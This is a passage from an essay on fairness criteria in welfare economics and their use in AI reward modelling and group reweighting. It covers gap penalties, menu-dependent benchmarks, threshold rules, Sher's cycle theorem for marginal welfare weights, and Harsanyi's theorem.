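An obvious way to combine the criteria is to penalize the gap between sacrifices. The scores in the table are the sum minus twice the gap, using the original benchmarks of 20 and 8. The table includes option D and an improved version of C that gives the second stakeholder 8 instead of 6.

| Option | Utilities | Sum | Gap | Sum minus 2 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
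| A | (21, 2) | 23 | 7 | 9 |
| B | (10, 10) | 20 | 12 | −4 |
| C | (13, 6) | 19 | 5 | 9 |
| Improved C | (13, 8) | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| D | (12, 0) | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Improved C scores below C, although it is better for one stakeholder and worse for neither. D comes first, although both stakeholders would be better off with C. So adding total welfare to the score doesn't cure the Pareto problem of the gap criterion, at least at this weight. (The breach doesn't need any information beyond utilities and a fixed benchmark, unlike the breaches in a well-known theorem of Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell.)

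With two people, some algebra shows where the trouble starts. If $k$ is the weight on the gap and $s_{\max}$ is the larger of the two sacrifices, then

$$\text{sum} - k \cdot \text{gap} = (1-k)\,\text{sum} + k\,(28 - 2\,s_{\max}),$$

where 28 is the total of the benchmarks. For $k$ below 1, the score is a sensible mixture of total welfare and concern for whoever sacrifices most, and it respects the Pareto principle. At $k = 1$ only the largest sacrifice counts. Above 1, total welfare has a negative weight, so the score rewards the developer for lowering it.

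The safe range for the penalty's weight depends on how the developer measures the gap. If the penalty adds up the gaps between all pairs of $n$ people, a gain to the person with the smallest sacrifice widens $n-1$ gaps, and the limit falls to $1/(n-1)$. A weight of 0.3 is then safe for three people but unsafe for ten. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, discuss a published formula that subtracts $1/n$ times the sum of all pairwise differences in utility. This weight is just below the limit, but Chen and Hooker see no clear reason to use it in other settings.

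They also object to using equality as a stand-in for fairness, because an inequality measure can score a transfer between two millionaires as highly as one that helps the very poor. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) similarly argues that an algorithmic fairness measure based only on inequality can't distinguish two systems that treat everyone equally, even if one gives everyone more. Philosophers call the general problem the levelling-down objection, since a measure of equality can improve when the better-off lose and nobody gains. The problem isn't limited to gap penalties. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) finds that two families of formal fairness definitions typically lead to strongly Pareto-dominated policies: those that limit disparities in decisions and those that limit the influence of legally protected characteristics such as race.

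Narrowing the gap between the best- and worst-off can also conflict with helping the worst-off. In *Fair Influence Maximization*, Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020) study how to choose a few people in a social network to spread something like a suicide-prevention message when the network contains several communities. They want a welfare function that respects the Pareto principle, favours transfers towards badly served communities, and favours a narrower gap between the best- and worst-served communities when total reach doesn't fall. They prove that no welfare function satisfies all their principles in every network. To take an invented example of the conflict, the utilities (1, 5, 6) and (2, 2, 8) have the same total, and the first list has the smaller gap, but the sum of logarithms ranks the second higher because its worst-off person has twice as much.

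If no links connect the communities, a standard family of formulas satisfies all the principles. Even then, someone has to choose how much total reach to give up to narrow the gap between communities. In a case study of landslide warnings in Sitka, Alaska, as the gap rose from 4% to 26% across settings, the loss of total reach fell from 36% to 5%.

Training a model on this score means accepting the Pareto breach and treating D as better than C overall, even though both stakeholders are worse off in D. Some philosophers think that we have a basic duty to strive for equality, but that duty might make D better in only one respect. A more promising defence is that the utilities leave out a real harm, which a large penalty could stand in for. People may resent unequal treatment, and a reward model fitted to judgements of single responses would miss this if the judges never see what others receive.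 But the developer would need evidence of that harm, and including the harm in the utilities would be cleaner. Without such evidence, I would treat any $k$ above 1 as a mistake.

### Measuring sacrifice from the best available option

AI training has no natural benchmark, so a developer might compare what each stakeholder gets with the best they could have got from any option on the menu. The score below is the sum of the utilities minus the largest sacrifice, where a stakeholder's sacrifice is the gap between those two amounts. Option E, with utilities (0, 20), is available only in the last two columns.

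| Option | Utilities | Sacrifices without E | Score without E | Sacrifices with E | Score with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (21, 2) | (0, 8) | 15 | (0, 18) | 5 |
| B | (10, 10) | (11, 0) | 9 | (11, 10) | 9 |
| C | (13, 6) | (8, 4) | 11 | (8, 14) | 5 |
| E | (0, 20) | – | – | (21, 0) | −1 |

Adding E changes the winner from A to B, although E comes last. E raises the second stakeholder's benchmark from 10 to 20, so A's 2 falls much further short of it. The ranking on each menu has no cycle, but an option's score depends on which other options are on the menu.

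Pairwise comparisons would not reveal this, because with two stakeholders and only two options, the score always agrees with the utilitarian sum. For example, B beats C by 17 to 15 when they are the only options, but loses to C by 9 to 11 once A is available. A developer who used this rule to label pairs would therefore train an ordinary utilitarian reward model, with no concern for sacrifice. If the developer instead scored whole batches of sampled responses, adding responses to a batch would never lower the benchmarks, so each response's score would stay the same or fall.

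Weinzierl avoids a similar problem by using targets that don't depend on what the planner can observe. If they did, he argues, evaluating a tax on height, gender and race together could give a different answer from evaluating the three taxes separately.

Still, menu dependence can be reasonable. A patient who gains two years of life from a treatment has a weak complaint if the best available drug would have given three, and a much stronger one if it would have given twenty. On this view, fairness partly depends on what was possible, so E adds relevant information even though nobody should choose it.

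The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an established theory of bargaining, works this way. It starts from what people would get if they reached no agreement, and moves everyone the same fraction of the way towards their best possible result. Chen and Hooker note that this allows for how hard it is to benefit each person. A version for short lists picks the option in which the smallest fraction any stakeholder gets is largest. If both stakeholders get 0 without an agreement, the rule picks C from the original three options, because C gives them 62% and 60% of their best results. Adding E raises the second stakeholder's best possible result, so C gives that stakeholder only 30% of it, and the rule picks B.

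The bargaining solution also shows how badly this idea can fail. Chen and Hooker point out that if one person can gain only when nobody else does, everyone must stay at the starting point, however much the others could have gained. There is a milder version of the same problem with E. The second stakeholder could have had 20 only if the first had received nothing, so it is doubtful that she can complain about not getting it. Anyone can also help her by adding extreme options that nobody will choose.

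A developer could limit the benchmark to options that someone could reasonably demand. If options that leave anyone with nothing don't count towards the benchmark, E has no effect and A still wins. Alternatively, the benchmark could be what each group could achieve with its own share. Rahmattalabi and colleagues describe a rule under which every community must do at least as well as it would if a share of the budget proportional to its size were spent within it. This benchmark depends on what is possible, but not on which solutions the planner lists. The analogue for training might be a model fitted only to one group's comparisons, with a fixed share of the computing budget. Rahmattalabi and colleagues also note that meeting such a minimum does not by itself reduce inequality.

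### Switching criteria at a threshold

A developer could use one criterion in some cases and another in the rest, instead of adding them together. Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, propose this for problems such as health budgets. They follow maximin while two people's utilities are close, and switch to the sum of utilities once the difference reaches a threshold, Δ. They switch because maximin would require continued spending on a patient who is very hard to treat, even when a small part of the money would do far more for the other patient. They argue that most people find this unreasonable.

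For two people, let $m$ be the smaller utility and $M$ the larger. The function is then

$$F = \begin{cases} m + M & \text{when } M - m \ge \Delta,\\ 2m + \Delta & \text{when } M - m < \Delta. \end{cases}$$

The extra Δ in the second line prevents a jump in the score. When the difference is exactly Δ, the better-off person has the minimum plus Δ, so both lines give the same score. Suppose we left it out and set Δ at 4. The utilities (10, 6) differ by 4 and score 16. If the second person's utility rises to 6.5, the difference is 3.5, the second line applies, and the score falls to 13, even though one person has gained and nobody has lost. With the extra 4, the score rises to 17.

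In the running example, the ranking is A-B-C (the utilitarian order) when Δ is below 3, B-A-C when Δ is between 3 and 11, and B-C-A (the maximin order) when Δ is above 11. Each value of Δ gives a consistent ranking. Hooker and Williams think Δ is easier to interpret than a weight on maximin, since it is the amount of inequality, in units of utility, at which efficiency takes priority. They suggest showing stakeholders the results of several values in typical cases, choosing the most popular or least objectionable value, and then applying it consistently.

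#### More than two people

Hooker and Williams extend the function to $n$ people as follows:

$$F = (n-1)\Delta + n\,u_{\min} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\; u_i - u_{\min} - \Delta).$$

This equals $\sum_i \max(u_i,\, u_{\min}+\Delta) - \Delta$. Everyone within Δ of the worst-off person is counted as having utility $u_{\min}+\Delta$, and everyone else is counted at their actual utility.

The function therefore has flat regions. With three people and Δ = 3, the utilities (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 3) all score 6. Training a policy on this score would not favor the third over the first, although two people are better off in the third. A small bonus for total utility would break the tie, but Chen and Hooker observe that the score would still not depend on how utility is shared among the people near the bottom.

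Chen and Hooker also correct an earlier claim that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lowers the function's score, which is true only for two people. With Δ = 3, the utilities (0, 1, 5) score 8, but moving one unit from the third person to the second gives (0, 2, 4), which scores 7. The function does pass a weaker test, which covers only transfers where everyone above some level gives the same amount and everyone below a lower level receives the same amount. For example, if the third person gives half a unit to each of the others, the score stays at 8. They think failing the stronger test may be acceptable, because the function is not meant to measure equality.

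Other cases are harder to accept. With four people and Δ = 4, the function gives (2, 2, 2, 26) a score of 40 and (2, 10, 10, 10) a score of 32, although both have a total of 32 and a minimum of 2. It ranks the option with three people at the bottom above the option with one because it counts each person at the bottom as having 6 rather than 2. Hooker and Williams notice a version of this when they apply the function to groups of different sizes. Even when one group is far behind all the others, the score contains an offset that is larger if that group is larger. A developer who uses the function for groups of users should check how much this offset affects the ranking.

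Chen and Hooker's own remedy for the flat regions is to maximise a series of functions. The first is the Hooker-Williams function, which they use to fix the utility of the worst-off person. They then maximise a second function to fix the next-lowest utility, and so on until the remaining people are more than Δ above the bottom. This takes everyone near the bottom into account, but it gives up the single score, and a small calculation shows that menu dependence can return. Take three people, Δ = 3, and these options:

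| Option | Utilities | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 1, 7) | 10 | 6 |
| Q | (0, 3, 5) | 8 | 8 |
| R | (1, 1, 4) | 9 | not reached |

P has the highest first score, so the procedure fixes the first person's utility at 0. That eliminates R, and Q then wins on the second function. If we remove P, which was not chosen, R beats Q on the first function and wins. This reversal is hard to defend as sensitivity to what was possible, since P matters only because of the order of the calculations.

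A later survey, *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021), describes the opposite kind of threshold, which starts with the utilitarian criterion and switches some people to maximin when inequality becomes too great. If someone is already more than Δ above the worst-off person, their further gains don't raise the score unless others gain too. This version does pass the stronger transfer test. Its score is flat for some gains to well-served people, whereas the original's is flat for some gains to badly served people.

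### Letting the level of welfare choose the criterion

The switch could also depend on how well off people are overall. In normal times, doctors often treat the sickest patients first, but under crisis guidelines they should save as many lives as possible. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) show in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* that a simple rule of this kind can rank options inconsistently.

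Suppose two patients have survival chances of 10% and 50%, and there is one ventilator, which doubles the chance of whoever gets it. In a crisis, when welfare is below 0.4, the planner maximizes average survival. In normal times, when welfare is at least 0.4, the planner maximizes the survival chance of the worst-off patient. Welfare is measured by whichever criterion is in use. If the planner maximizes the average, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and welfare is 0.55, so the planner should have used the worst-off criterion. If the planner uses that criterion, the weaker patient gets the ventilator and welfare is 0.20, so the planner should have used the average.

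Letting each option's own average decide how to score it prevents cycles, because every option then has one fixed score, but it can lower the score when a patient gains. For example, (0.2, 0.5) has an average of 0.35 and scores 0.35, but raising the second patient's value to 0.7 raises the average to 0.45 and lowers the score to 0.2. The Hooker-Williams function has much the same problem without its extra Δ.

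Echenique and colleagues instead require the welfare level that selects the criterion to equal the welfare level that the criterion produces. In their simplest version, welfare $v$ solves

$$v = (1-v)\times\text{average} + v\times\text{minimum}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{\text{average}}{1+\text{average}-\text{minimum}}.$$

Here utilities are survival probabilities, and the weight on the worst-off person rises smoothly with welfare. Giving the ventilator to the stronger patient now scores 0.38, and giving it to the weaker one 0.30, so the stronger patient gets it. If the weaker patient's initial chance of survival were 40% instead of 10%, the scores would be 0.54 and 0.57, and the weaker patient would get it. The score depends only on an option's own utilities and rises whenever everyone gains, so it avoids all the inconsistencies above.

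More generally, Echenique and colleagues prove that a ranking can be represented in this self-referential way, with concern for the worst-off rising continuously as welfare rises, if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The distinctive axiom is *increasing inequality aversion*: if an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it must remain better when all utilities are scaled down by the same factor.

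In the reverse case, concern for the worst-off grows as welfare falls. Governments have sometimes acted this way. For example, when the United States gave schools emergency funds in 2021, it restricted cuts to high-poverty schools. An extreme version uses maximin until everyone is above some minimum level, then uses the average. With a minimum level of 5, (5, 50) scores 5 and (5.1, 50) scores 27.55. This jump doesn't violate the Pareto principle, because the score rises when someone gains. It would still be a problem in training, because a tiny error in a learned reward could change the score a lot.

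Neither direction is more consistent, so the choice between them is a moral one. Both also need utilities whose overall level means something. Under the formula above, (0.1, 0.5) scores 0.25 and beats an outcome that gives each person 0.24. Doubling all the utilities reverses this ranking, because the unequal outcome then scores 0.43 and the equal one scores 0.48. The reversal is intended for survival probabilities, because doubling them makes people better off. But doubling a reward model's scores may only change the unit, and the ranking could then reverse even though nobody's situation had changed.

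## What if fairness enters as weights that change along the way?

Every mixture so far scores whole options. A planner could instead look only at the next small change, give each person's gain or loss a weight, and make the change if the weighted total is positive. Fairness then enters through the weights, which the planner recalculates after every change. In tax theory, a series of such changes can often undo itself, which matters here because developers who reweight groups of users during training use much the same method.

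### Weights without an objective

Standard tax theory derives welfare weights from a social welfare function. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2016) instead have the planner choose the weights directly, and the weights can reflect considerations unrelated to how much anyone would enjoy an extra dollar.

Suppose a small reform changes person $i$'s tax by $\Delta T_i$ and leaves total revenue unchanged. If $g_i$ is the person's weight, the reform is desirable when

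$$\sum_i g_i\,\Delta T_i < 0.$$

If A's weight is 1.2 and B's is 1, moving a dollar of tax from A to B passes the test, and the reverse fails. A tax system is optimal when no small, budget-neutral reform passes.

Saez and Stantcheva argue that suitable weights can express several alternatives to utilitarianism. Libertarian weights rise with the tax a person already pays. Weights for poverty alleviation are higher for people whose consumption is below a poverty line. The usual formulas for optimal taxes still apply, with the new weights in place of the old ones. The method also respects a local version of the Pareto principle. As long as every weight is positive, a small reform that helps someone and hurts nobody always counts as an improvement.

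Saez and Stantcheva state that the planner never writes down an overall objective. Each tax system comes with its own weights, so two systems can each be optimal by their own weights, and the method then gives no way to choose between them.

### Can any ranking agree with the weights?

Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, asks whether any ranking of whole tax systems is consistent with using the weights to evaluate small reforms. He considers a tax system that changes gradually while revenue stays constant. If the weighted effect is a gain at every point, the final system should rank above the initial one. If it is zero at every point, the two should tie. A ranking that meets both conditions rationalises the weights. It can leave some pairs of systems unranked, but it must not contain a cycle.

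Sher's example has two types of taxpayer, A and B, equal in number and productivity. Someone who earns $z$ bears an effort cost of $z^2/2$. The state can set a different marginal rate on earnings and a different lump sum for each type. The weights are libertarian, so whoever pays more tax gets a higher weight.

A person can pay quite different amounts of tax and be equally well off. In this example, someone facing a marginal rate of 58% earns 0.42, and a lump sum can bring their total tax to 0.333 and their utility to exactly zero. At 82% they earn only 0.18, and a total tax of 0.167 brings their utility to zero. The table uses these two cases and a lump-sum transfer of 0.01 from A to B. Average revenue is 0.25 per person in every row.

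| Policy | Marginal rates (A, B) | Tax paid (A, B) | Utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58%, 82% | 0.333, 0.167 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 82%, 58% | 0.167, 0.333 | 0, 0 |
| 3 (policy 2 plus the transfer) | 82%, 58% | 0.177, 0.323 | −0.01, 0.01 |
| 4 (policy 1 plus the transfer) | 58%, 82% | 0.343, 0.157 | −0.01, 0.01 |

Policies 1 and 2 tie, because the planner can move gradually from one to the other without changing anyone's utility. Policy 3 beats policy 2, because B pays more tax there, which makes a transfer to B a weighted gain. Policies 3 and 4 tie for the same reason as 1 and 2. But policy 1 beats policy 4, because A now pays more tax, which makes cancelling the transfer a gain. These four comparisons form a cycle, so no consistent ranking can contain them all.

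Any weights that rise with tax paid produce the cycle, whatever their formula. The cycle still occurs if the transfer is much smaller than 0.01.

#### Which weights avoid cycles

Sher calls weights *structurally utilitarian* if a person always has the same weight in any two situations that leave them equally well off. His main theorem is that these weights, and no others, can be rationalised. They are also exactly the weights that come from maximising

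$$W = \sum_i F_i(U_i),$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $F_i$ is a function that may differ from person to person. The theorem assumes that utility depends on consumption minus a cost of effort, and that each person's weight depends only on their own consumption, income and fixed characteristics.

"Utilitarian" is a loose description of this family, because judgements about fairness can shape the functions $F_i$. In Berg and Piacquadio's formula, which belongs to this family, each person's benchmark is fixed and the rest of their weight depends on how well off they are.

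The proof generalises the example. If the weights are not structurally utilitarian, some group's weight changes when its members work less, even though compensation keeps them equally well off. Sher chooses a transfer between that group and a second one so that the transfer is a weighted gain before the change in work and a weighted loss after it. A third group absorbs any change in revenue while its members stay equally well off. The same four comparisons then form a cycle.

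Sher proves that the cycle can also arise when tax depends only on income, which matters because real governments can rarely set a separate tax for each person. He also considers poverty alleviation, where the weights fall as consumption rises towards the poverty line. These weights fail because someone who works longer hours and consumes more can be as well off as someone who works and consumes less, but have a lower weight.

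Libertarian weights can be consistent if nobody's income responds to taxes. A person's tax then determines how well off they are, so a weight that depends on the tax also depends only on utility. For example, if the weight is $1 + t$ for someone who pays tax $t$, the planner is minimising the sum of $t + t^2/2$ over everyone. The cycle in the table cannot arise, because moving from policy 1 to policy 2 would now make A better off and B worse off. This special case is of limited use, since much of optimal tax theory is about how people respond to taxes.

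### A loop with three stakeholders

Reward models have no incomes or tax payments, only learned rewards that stand in for utilities. Weights that depend only on utilities can still lead to inconsistency if one stakeholder's weight depends on another's utility.

Suppose three stakeholders start with utilities (0, 0, 0) and have weights $(1+u_2,\, 1,\, 1)$, where $u_2$ is the second stakeholder's utility. The first stakeholder's gains therefore count for more as the second's utility rises.

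| Move to | Change in utilities | Weight on the first stakeholder | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, −0.9) | (0, 1, −0.9) | rises from 1 to 2 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| (1, 1, −2.8) | (1, 0, −1.9) | 2 | 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 |
| (1, 0, −1.7) | (0, −1, 1.1) | falls from 2 to 1 | −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 |
| (0, 0, −0.6) | (−1, 0, 1.1) | 1 | −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 |

Every move is a weighted gain, but the final state leaves the third stakeholder worse off than at the start and no one better off. Smaller steps would not prevent this, because the first stakeholder's weight changes only while their utility is constant, so every part of every move is also a weighted gain.

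The problem arises because the first stakeholder's utility rises by 1 when it counts double and falls by 1 when it counts once. Together, these changes add 1 to the weighted total, although the first stakeholder is back where they started. Subtracting the third stakeholder's loss of 0.6 leaves 0.4, which is the sum of the four recorded gains of 0.1.

#### The general condition

Weights avoid such loops if they point in the same direction as the slopes of some fixed formula $W$. That is,

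$$w_i(u) = \lambda(u)\,\frac{\partial W}{\partial u_i}$$

for some positive $\lambda$, which may vary with $u$ but must be the same for all stakeholders at any one point. The common factor makes no difference because multiplying everyone's weight by the same number cannot turn a gain into a loss.

For smooth, positive weights, calculus gives a direct test. In the neighbourhood of any point, a suitable $W$ exists if and only if, for every three stakeholders $i$, $j$ and $k$,

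$$w_i\!\left(\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial u_j}-\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial u_k}\right)+w_j\!\left(\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial u_k}-\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial u_i}\right)+w_k\!\left(\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial u_i}-\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial u_j}\right)=0 .$$

(This is an application of Frobenius's theorem.) With weights of $(1+u_2, 1, 1)$, the left-hand side is −1 everywhere, so no formula fits.

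The test involves three stakeholders at a time, so it cannot fail when there are only two. On a plot of one stakeholder's utility against the other's, the neutral changes through any point form a downward-sloping curve that divides the plane into a better side and a worse side. A change that counts as a gain can only cross towards the better side, so a series of gains can never return to its starting point. If the third stakeholder dropped out of the example, the weights $(1+u_2, 1)$ would match the fixed formula $u_1 + \ln(1+u_2)$ as long as $u_2$ stayed above −1. With three stakeholders, the neutral changes need not join up into a surface. They can instead wind round like a spiral staircase, so a series of neutral changes can go once round and end at a different height.

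Sher's example needs only two types because the weights depend on tax paid, which can change while both types' utilities stay the same.

A weight may depend on other people. For example, a rule can give a weight of 3 to whoever is worst off, 2 to the next and 1 to the best off. Every weight then depends on everyone's position, but the formula is fixed: three times the lowest utility plus twice the middle one plus the highest. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, shows that if a ranking meets some standard conditions (it is continuous, respects the Pareto principle and needs only cardinal full comparability), it must be a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that may vary.

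### Three things that do not fit together

Behind the cycles is an older conflict. Sher describes three things that a planner might want:

- The evaluation takes account of values beyond people's preferences, such as rights or desert, which can differ between two options even when everyone's utility is the same.
- It respects some form of the Pareto principle.
- It fits a consistent overall ranking.

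Amartya Sen, and later Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, showed that ranking outcomes partly by fairness, independently of how well off people are, conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose each person is as well off in X as in Y, but X ranks higher because it is fairer. This ranking breaches the Pareto principle if the principle requires a tie whenever everyone is indifferent. It can also breach a weaker version that applies only when everyone gains. If Y is improved very slightly for everyone, and tiny improvements cannot reverse a strict ranking, X still ranks above the improved Y, even though everyone is better off in the improved Y.

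Sen took this as a reason not to insist on the Pareto principle, while Kaplow and Shavell took it as a reason to leave values beyond welfare out of policy assessment. Saez and Stantcheva's method appears to keep both these values and the Pareto principle, but Sher's theorem shows that it does so without producing a consistent ranking.

Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet offer a partial solution. They argue that a social welfare function can accommodate many ideas of fairness, because fairness can guide how the planner measures each person's well-being and compares it with other people's. Berg and Piacquadio do this when they measure utility against what a person would have had without taxes. But Fleurbaey and Maniquet do not dispute that, under the stronger form of the Pareto principle, two options that everyone finds equally good must still rank equally, however unfairly one of them came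 about. They also criticise choosing weights directly, arguing that only a social welfare function gives social preferences that are both consistent and Paretian.

Sher would rather question the Pareto principle. If taxation wrongs people by taking what they are entitled to, he argues, it misdescribes the wrong to say that heavily taxed people's dollars should count for more. It is better to subtract the wrong from welfare:

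$$W = \alpha\sum_i U_i - (1-\alpha)\sum_i s(t_i),$$

where $s(t_i)$ is the moral cost of taking $t_i$ from person $i$ and $\alpha$ is the weight on ordinary welfare. Like Weinzierl's mixed objective, this gives every policy one fixed number, so it cannot produce a cycle.

For the four tax policies, let $s(t) = t^2$. Total utility is zero in every row, so the ranking depends only on the sum of squared taxes, which is 0.136 for policy 3, 0.139 for policies 1 and 2, and 0.142 for policy 4. The formula ranks policy 3 above policy 4, and breaking that tie removes the cycle. But it also violates the Pareto principle. At $\alpha = 1/2$, policy 3 would still rank above policy 4 if waste under policy 3 left both types 0.001 worse off without changing their taxes.

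Whether that loss of welfare is justified depends on one's view of rights, and economic theory can't settle it. But anyone can at least see from the formula how much welfare would be lost to avoid a given wrong. Changing weights, by contrast, can lead to the same kind of loss through a series of changes that each look like an improvement.

### Is advice about the next step enough?

A defender of local weights could answer that governments start from the tax system they have and ask advisers which small reform to make next, not how to rank every possible system. The weights give a clear ranking of small reforms, and as long as they are positive, no single step chosen this way can hurt someone without helping anyone else.

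The damage also shrinks quickly as the loop gets smaller. In the three-stakeholder example, the first two stakeholders' utilities each move up and down by 1, and the apparent gain is 1. If they moved by only 0.1, the apparent gain would be 0.01. A government that makes a few small reforms and then changes its mind about the weights would probably never notice the inconsistency.

This argument supports using the method for occasional advice, but it doesn't make the advice consistent. Sher's construction works with arbitrarily small changes, so a planner cannot avoid the cycles by staying close to the starting point. In the example, a hundred laps of side 0.1 produce the same profit on paper as one lap of side 1, and can hide the same loss to the third stakeholder. The defence is therefore weakest for a process that takes many small steps and recalculates the weights at each one.

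### Reweighting groups during training

Training a language model is such a process if the developer resets the groups' weights at each step. The economics index IDEAS lists three later works that cite *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, all in public economics. Citation lists are incomplete, but this one suggests that nobody has yet applied the theorem to AI training. What follows is an inference from the mathematics above, not a finding about trained models. It treats each group's average reward under the current policy as that group's utility, $u_i$.

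Many reweighting rules turn out to follow a fixed objective, even when the developer never wrote one down.

| Weight on group $i$ | Fixed objective that the rule follows |
|---|---|
| Constant | Weighted sum |
| $1/u_i$ (for positive rewards) | Sum of logarithms |
| Shortfall below a fixed benchmark | Minus half the sum of squared shortfalls |
| $e^{-\eta u_i}$, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1 | A smoothed version of the minimum |
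| 1 for the worst-off group, 0 for the rest | Minimum |
| 1 plus the group's distance below the average | Sum minus half the sum of squared distances from the average |
| 1 plus the group's distance below the best-served group | None, with three or more groups |

The simplest safe rule makes each group's weight depend only on that group's own reward. Adding up the areas under the weight curves then gives the objective. Rescaling all the weights together is harmless too, since it changes only the size of the step. (A fixed objective can have other faults. The rule based on distance below the average gives a group a negative weight once its reward is more than 1 above the average, and it then breaches the Pareto principle.)

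The rule in the last row fails the test above when the third group is the best served and the other two groups have different rewards, because the left-hand side then equals $u_1 - u_2$. A developer might choose between this rule and the one in the row before it without much thought, since they look almost the same and both raise the weight of groups that lag behind.

Here is a loop for that rule. Each row shows the rewards after a gradual change. The weights are recalculated continuously during each change, and every part of every change is a weighted gain.

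| Stage | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| After change 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 11.39 |
| After change 2 | 4.88 | 10.88 | 14.88 |
| After change 3 | 4.20 | 14.20 | 14.20 |
| After change 4 | 5.53 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

All three groups end up 0.47 worse off than they began. The rule allows this loop, but a training run might not follow it, because an optimiser heads roughly in the direction of fastest improvement rather than along any improving path. If training could only move reward between groups without changing the total, this rule would behave exactly like the rule based on the average and lead to equal rewards, because the two differ only by an amount that is the same for every group. The risk arises when the total can also change.

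#### A run that never settles

For some rules, following the direction of fastest improvement is no protection. Suppose that training can move reward freely between three groups but cannot change the total, and that the weights are

$$w_1 = 1+u_2-u_3,\qquad w_2 = 1+u_3-u_1,\qquad w_3 = 1+u_1-u_2 .$$

At (0.3, 0, −0.3), the weights are 1.3, 0.4 and 1.3, so training moves reward from the second group to the other two. If the steps are small, the run passes through (0, −0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3, 0) and then returns to (0.3, 0, −0.3), so each group in turn is the best served. Every step raises the weighted sum at the current weights, but the run repeats this cycle forever, and a smaller learning rate would only slow the cycle down.

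Developers are unlikely to choose these weights on purpose, but the example helps distinguish two reasons a training run might oscillate. Large steps can make a run overshoot even when its objective is consistent, and smaller steps fix that. If the weights don't correspond to any objective, smaller steps may not help.

#### Weights that depend on something else

Developers might also base weights on things other than the groups' current rewards, such as how fast a group's reward has been improving, how often the model refuses the group's requests, or how many of the group's comparisons were in the last batch. Like tax paid in Sher's example, these can change while everyone's reward stays the same, so two groups are enough for a cycle.

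Suppose the model can refuse many of a group's requests but keep the group's average reward unchanged by answering the rest better. If refusals raise a group's weight, the developer can shift them from group A to group B without affecting either group's reward, and so reverse the verdict on a transfer between the two. The developer may well think refusals are unfair in themselves, in which case Sher's alternative suggests subtracting a fixed penalty for them from the objective instead of giving extra weight to the people who experience them.

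Weights that depend on earlier steps are harder to classify. Some group-robust methods raise a group's weight by a small factor whenever its loss is high, so the weights reflect the whole history of the run. Such weights can't be computed from the current rewards alone, and single steps may look inconsistent. But in the standard convex setting, the updates solve a fixed problem, minimizing the worst group's loss, and the average of the policies over the run approaches the solution. Large neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, so for them the guarantee is only suggestive. A rule that fails the test at each step may therefore still serve a consistent aim, but the developer should be able to say what that aim is.

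#### Comparing finished models

A consistent objective matters most after training, when developers usually have to choose among several versions of a model, saved at different points in a run or trained with different settings. If the objective is fixed, they can score every version and keep the best, even if the optimiser took an erratic path or got stuck. Weights that follow no objective provide no such common score, so each version can look best under its own weights, just as two tax systems can each be optimal under theirs.

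The safest course is to write down the objective first and take the weights from its slopes. A developer who prefers to set the weights by hand can at least run the three-group test, which needs only the formula for the weights. If there is no formula, the developer can do a cruder check by recording each group's average reward at regular intervals, on a fixed set of prompts and with a fixed reward model, and looking for a later version of the model that is worse for some group and better for none. Finding one would not prove that the weights are at fault, since ordinary training noise can have the same effect. But if the pattern keeps recurring when the steps are small, the weights are a likely cause.

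## Does a mixed criterion stay consistent under chance and over time?

In every example so far, the planner knew how well off each option would leave people. Often a planner knows only the probability of each outcome, and an AI agent may make many decisions before anyone can add up the results. In these cases, a criterion that ranks known outcomes consistently can still lead a planner to reverse a plan halfway through. One way to avoid this is to replace the mixed criterion with a weighted sum of utilities, which a well-known theorem seems to require.

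### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over the outcomes.
- The planner also ranks prospects by expected utility, using some number $W$ for the social value of each outcome.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner.

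$W$ must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. If the planner also applies the Pareto principle to prospects, all the weights are positive.

The core of the proof, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) present it in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, is a comparison of two coin tosses. Here is a simple version. Some benefit is worth 1 to Ann and 1 to Bob. In one prospect, the coin decides whether both of them get it or neither does. In the other, the coin decides which one of them gets it. Either way each person has a 50% chance, so both are indifferent, and the planner must be too:

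$$\tfrac12 W(1,1)+\tfrac12 W(0,0)=\tfrac12 W(1,0)+\tfrac12 W(0,1).$$

If we set $W(0,0)$ to zero, helping both people is worth exactly as much as helping Ann alone plus helping Bob alone, so $W$ can't include a bonus for when people end up equal.

Mixed criteria usually contain such a bonus. For example, a criterion might add half the sum of utilities to half the lower utility. Helping both people then scores 1.5, but helping either one alone scores 0.5. The equation therefore fails, and a planner who uses this score must give up one of Harsanyi's premises.

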